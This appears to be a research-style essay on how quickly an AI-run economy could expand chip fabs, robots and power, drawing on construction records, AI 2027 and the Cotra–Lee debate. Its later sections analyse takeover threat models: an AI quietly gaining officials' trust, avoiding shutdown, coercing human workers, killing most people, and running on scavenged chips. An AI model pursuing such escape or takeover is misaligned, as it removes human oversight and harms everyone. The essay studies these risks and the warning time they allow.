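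The engineer also considers robots mainly as workers in and around fabs. Robots could do more for the suppliers, by building optics factories and making the machines that polish mirrors. Given the times in the tables, this would hardly matter within two or three years. The estimate may therefore be about right for its own period but of little use for the decade after. The engineer would change their mind if, for example, ASML went from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. The current plan is to reach about 110.

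### Are chips the bottleneck?

In a discussion of the first part of Damon Binder's series on growth, one reader expected advanced chips to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year with today's technology. Binder disagreed, arguing that chip factories are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs and that, if they take longer to build, the economy can compensate by building more of them.

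A rough calculation supports him for steady growth. Machines make up most of a fab's cost, and the building accounts for 20 to 40 per cent. With the typical times above, the money spent on a fab sits idle for an average of about two years before the fab works well. An economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year becomes about four times as large in two years, so it would need roughly four times as much capital in fabs as it would if they opened at once. Raising fabs' share of capital from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, for example, would slow growth a little but not stop it.

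The reader replied that the answer depends on whether a huge increase in spending can make up for long lead times in so complex an industry. If it can't, chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling, even if not at the first. Binder also doubted that chips would hold back the transition, but he had not studied the question in detail and acknowledged that his model might obscure the problem by including chips in a larger industry. This seems likely, given how broad the model's industries are.

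Older chip processes may be easier to expand quickly than EUV. Many of the chips in a robot, such as those that control its motors, do not need the finest patterns, and the Kumamoto fab, which makes older chips, reached volume production within 32 months. Older processes still depend on some of the same suppliers, because many use ASML's immersion machines, whose lenses also come from Zeiss. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, twice as many as EUV machines, and is planning the same 30 per cent increase for both. Computing is harder to move to older processes because older chips do less work per watt. A builder who relied on them would need more power stations, which are also slow to build.

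For its first few years, an AI-run economy would therefore depend mainly on fabs that already exist or are under construction. It could get many more chips for its own use by taking over production lines that now make chips for phones and personal computers. A fab can switch to another design on the same process without new lithography machines, though the change takes at least one production run. AI servers would still need more of the fast memory that is already scarce.

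## How buildout optimists and takeover sceptics read the records

If AI systems and robots could do most human work, new factories and power stations would be worth far more, and their owners would have more reason to build them quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect economic and military pressure of this kind to push construction beyond its current pace. Leaving out delays from permits, they put the lead time for power plants and high-tech factories at one to three years, with Tesla's Shanghai factory, at ten months, as the extreme. (Ten months is about right.)

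Their growth estimate comes from what they call a toy example, not from the record. In it, automated factories can build an equal number of new factories in two years, and three-quarters of them are used for this. The number of factories then grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

Replacing the two years with Shanghai's ten months would make the stock double in about a year, but only if the existing factories also made all the materials and machines for their successors in those ten months. Tesla's factory did not do this. If the two years are instead only a delay before new factories open, as in the one-sector equation used for the growth models, cutting the delay to ten months shortens the doubling time from 2.5 years to 1.9.

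### Pressure to build faster

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster construction mainly because countries compete with each other. A country that kept slow permitting would give up growth and military strength, and any country that waived its permits could soon own most of the world's industry. Robots that work around the clock would speed up construction further.

Pressure makes people build faster, as the American war economy showed, but there it also made them compete for the same scarce parts. A country that required no permits would still have to wait for transformers and lithography machines. Crews at Abilene already worked around the clock, so some fast builds include the gain from nonstop work. Robots that never stop would probably do more to help ordinary sites match the record than to help anyone beat it. That would be more useful to an industrial base than a new record, because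 it would shorten build times generally.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate what robots would earn if factory construction were not a bottleneck. A robot that worked about five times the hours of a person earning $50,000 a year could bring in $250,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in less than six months. Owners could then afford to double their number of robots twice a year, but MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the speed of making robots would be the limit at first.

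### Wartime conversion in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story of a rapid AI buildout. In its scenario, by the end of 2027 AI systems are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every mental task. The United States and China then set up special economic zones, where an AI acts as central planner and the government waives most rules. Workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere build the factories, and the AI gives them detailed instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the rest of the world makes it grow faster.

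Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the buildout in their scenario to the conversion of car factories to planes and tanks in the Second World War, rather than to a record build. They expect a similar conversion, only faster because superintelligent systems would manage it. Car factories would make robots, which would help build better factories. The zones would also start making mining machines and solar panels before their needs outgrew what the human economy could supply. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they basically agree with MacAskill and Moorhouse's account of the industrial explosion, so the two works are not independent support for the same growth rate.

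Building a million humanoid robots a month would take little metal compared with car production. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a humanoid robot weighs about a tenth as much as a car and that the world makes roughly 100 million cars a year. A year's output of 12 million robots would then weigh as much as 1.2 million cars, or about 1 per cent of the car industry's output. Shortages of motors, sensors or chips seem more likely to hold up production than a shortage of metal.

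Conversion is a less convincing precedent for the growth that follows it. American shipyards could grow quickly in the war because they took steel from other users. A robot economy that had outgrown its suppliers would have to expand mines, mills and power stations as well. *AI 2027* also notes that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory does not make presses, machine tools or buildings, so this is weak evidence that a factory could reproduce itself in that time.

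In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, cites Ford's plant at Willow Run. It was making a bomber an hour three years after the American government asked Ford for a bomber factory. The scenario assumes that if officials in the 1940s could do this in three years, a superintelligence could do it in one, though Alexander admits he is sceptical.

He attributes Ford's speed to nearly unlimited money, government support, talented people, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. A superintelligence could improve greatly on the talent but hardly on the money, and it would still depend on the capacity of firms like Ford. Better management and design would therefore have to save two years out of three, and the comparison contains no evidence that they could. Willow Run is also a famous success, so it has the same selection bias as the other records.

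Kokotajlo seems more confident. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of a podcast interview, he expects superintelligent systems to create a robot economy in months. Rodriguez, who introduces the interview, says this might begin with superintelligent systems controlling today's most advanced robots, or coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. Optimists like Kokotajlo see a record as the best that human organisers have managed so far, and see no reason why a better organiser couldn't beat it.

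### Two forecasts of self-sufficient AI

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, debate when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. In an earlier post, *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she called it plausible within five to ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

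Lee bases his forecast partly on machines he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's cars now drive themselves, yet he expects it to be years before most taxis are driverless. Once somebody has a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a human body, he expects it to be another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

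These examples have a selection problem too, since two slow cases prove no more about robots in general than two fast ones. Lee says he could not explain exactly why Starship didn't grow faster, but he suspects low profit margins were part of the reason. An AI that wanted robots for its own survival would not need each one to make money, but it would still have to keep them working, and Lee doubts that today's humanoids are durable enough. Robots that break down often, for example because an elbow motor wears out every week, would need many other robots to repair them.

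Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years is less pessimistic than it sounds. Cotra suggests that factories may be making about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If output doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million after about 13 years and a billion after 16 or 17, both within Lee's range. To reach 100 million in ten years, output would have to multiply by about two and a half each year. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown faster than that, though that industry was already much more developed.

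Cotra and Lee therefore disagree more about whether a good enough robot exists than about how quickly factories could multiply it. Cotra thinks the main problem with today's humanoids is their software. If so, better AI could make the existing bodies useful almost at once, and production has already begun to grow. Lee thinks their hands, batteries and durability need work first, and that nobody can predict how long that work will take. He compares it with the work on Waymo's software, which handled 99 per cent of cases ten years ago but took far longer than expected to handle the rest.

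They also discussed what they would watch over the next two or three years.

| What might happen | Effect on Cotra's forecast | Effect on Lee's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots quickly become numerous, cheap and reliable | Supports it | Earlier, even if the robots' hands are still poor |
| General-purpose robotics stagnates | Later, for the route that depends on robots | Supports it |
| Specialised robots spread but humanoids stay rare | Still counts as progress | Supports it, because people would still do the remaining work |
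| People do as much of the work of making chips and power as now | Later | Supports it |

The two disagree about who could run and repair the factories once they are built. Neither mentions construction records, and another data centre built in four months would probably not change either forecast.

### Control without new factories

Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for AI systems to drive humanity extinct, but they could take control with much less. In *AI 2027*, humans probably lose their last chance to stay in charge in December 2027, before the special economic zones exist, because officials have come to trust and depend on the AI. The AI avoids an open coup because people could probably still switch it off. It kills almost everyone only in mid-2030, when robots and factories already cover much of the world. In this story, construction speed affects how long the AI needs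 people but hardly affects whether it gains power over them.

Such a takeover might not need superintelligence. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they worked together. They could get some of those resources by taking over existing companies or factories.

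An AI in control could also keep people at work. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society through workers wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse. *The Industrial Explosion* also describes AI-directed human labour as the first stage of an industrial explosion. Directing people would let an AI use today's factories and train workers to do whatever its robots could not.

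The risk of takeover depends partly on how many human workers an AI would need. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She can imagine that number falling to thousands, with millions of robots doing everything else. An AI might then find enough workers by coercing some people and recruiting willing defectors. Lee expects it to need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs that robots cannot finish are scattered around the world, and even a single such job at a mine in Chile requires someone at that mine.

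Record builders largely avoid this difficulty. xAI could concentrate its crews and equipment on one site in Memphis for a few months, but maintenance has to go on everywhere at once, for as long as the machines are in use.

### Running on what is left

Some people on AI safety forums argue that takeover scenarios understate logistics. One of them says much of the feared danger depends on an unstated assumption that a superintelligence could do without long supply chains. If it could not, an AI that killed or disabled the people who run the power grid would lose its electricity within days, long before it could build replacements for anything.

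Another participant replied with a much smaller starting point, a single AI about as clever as John von Neumann, running on one chip with its own solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots would scavenge more chips and panels, and each new set could run another copy of the AI. Solar panels can last 30 years and well-kept chips for decades, and the world has hundreds of millions of chips. The sceptic had assumed that the AI would depend on the grid. He agreed that an AI that didn't could rebuild its supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

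With no humans left to oppose it, the AI could build slowly, provided that its equipment lasted long enough. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, 67 per cent would still work after 45 months, the typical time for a new line of advanced chips, and 47 per cent after 86 months, the typical time if Zeiss needed a new factory first. Building at the fastest documented speed would cut the 45 months to 34 and leave 74 per cent working. If a quarter of the chips failed each year instead, only 34 per cent would still work after 45 months, so how long the equipment lasts matters more here than how fast the AI can build.

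These times assume that ASML, Zeiss and the chipmakers are working normally with their present staff. An AI that had just killed those people would first have to learn their jobs. It could try simpler methods, such as writing the patterns on chips with electron beams. This avoids Zeiss's mirrors but is so slow that it might need millions of machines, which would also have to be built.

The sceptic's argument also matters for safety before a takeover. If an AI needs a year or more of physical preparation, people have longer to notice what it is doing. An AI that still depends on human industry also has more reason to bargain with people.

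### Repairs and unwritten knowledge

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, it could take the rest of humanity decades to get the fabs running again. Much of what the workers know is *tacit knowledge*, skill they use but have not written down, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. People in today's advanced fabs already spend most of their time on repairs, according to the Samsung engineer, so much of the work left for them depends on this knowledge.

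Cotra has two answers. Companies could train AI systems on these tasks while the workers are still there, because automating the work would be profitable. AI systems might also learn well enough to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

TSMC's experience in Arizona gives some support to both the optimists and the sceptics. A shortage of experienced installers delayed the fab, but its early yields were then slightly higher than those in Taiwan. So a new team can acquire unwritten knowledge quite quickly when it can learn from an experienced one. Nobody has tested how long it would take if no experienced people were left to teach it.

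An AI would therefore do better to wait until people had automated the work than to start from textbooks. The AI in *AI 2027* does wait, although mainly to make its victory more certain.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the problem that the many suppliers further up the chain may have less reason to pay for specialised automation. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of the work at these suppliers. They would need to, because a smaller industrial base needs fewer of each part but nearly as many different parts. A country with a tenth as many fabs still needs people or robots that can repair each kind of machine in them.

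### Skipping the factories

Nanotechnology could make construction records irrelevant if it produced molecule-sized machines that copy themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that fruit flies can double their biomass in less than a week, and suggest that industry might one day grow as fast. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) treats such comparisons as weak evidence on their own. Cotra thinks it is hard to justify giving this route a very low probability, while Lee thinks it might take decades to develop, and factory construction speeds are almost no evidence for either view.

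### Different evidence or different AI

Epoch AI complains that people who debate the future of AI focus on how capable the systems will be and rarely consider how hard particular technologies are to build. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying what the AI can do, and estimating how long the work would take. The same approach can separate the two kinds of disagreement about a fast buildout.

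Even if optimists and sceptics all assumed AI that matches the best human experts at all mental work and can control today's robots, they would still disagree about how many people it takes to make chips and electricity, how long a humanoid robot lasts before it needs repair, and whether its hands are good enough. Researchers could answer much of this now, because these are questions about the present. Cotra wants someone to map the whole production chain behind AI and record what people and robots each do in it. Historians could work out how much of Willow Run's three years went on decisions and redesign, where better managers might have saved time, and how much went on waiting for tools.

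Other disagreements arise because people imagine different kinds of AI. Alexander explains that in the scenario, AI systems first improve their own software inside data centres, and reach full superintelligence before factories have changed much. The buildout then starts with robots and factories designed by that superintelligence, which is far more capable than any engineer. Lee's examples of slow progress and the construction records both come from ordinary companies, so neither can show what a superintelligence would achieve.

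Cotra and Lee are closer on this than their forecasts suggest. Lee has said he would not be surprised if AI had the mental abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but he expects it to have too few physical bodies. They disagree more about how quickly systems far beyond human intelligence could invent something radically new.

The order of events also affects how much warning people would get. Cotra's ten-year forecast has software and physical automation advancing together, in which case robot production should rise visibly for years before AI becomes self-sufficient. In *AI 2027*, most of the robots come after superintelligence, so anyone waiting for the signs in the table above would see them too late.
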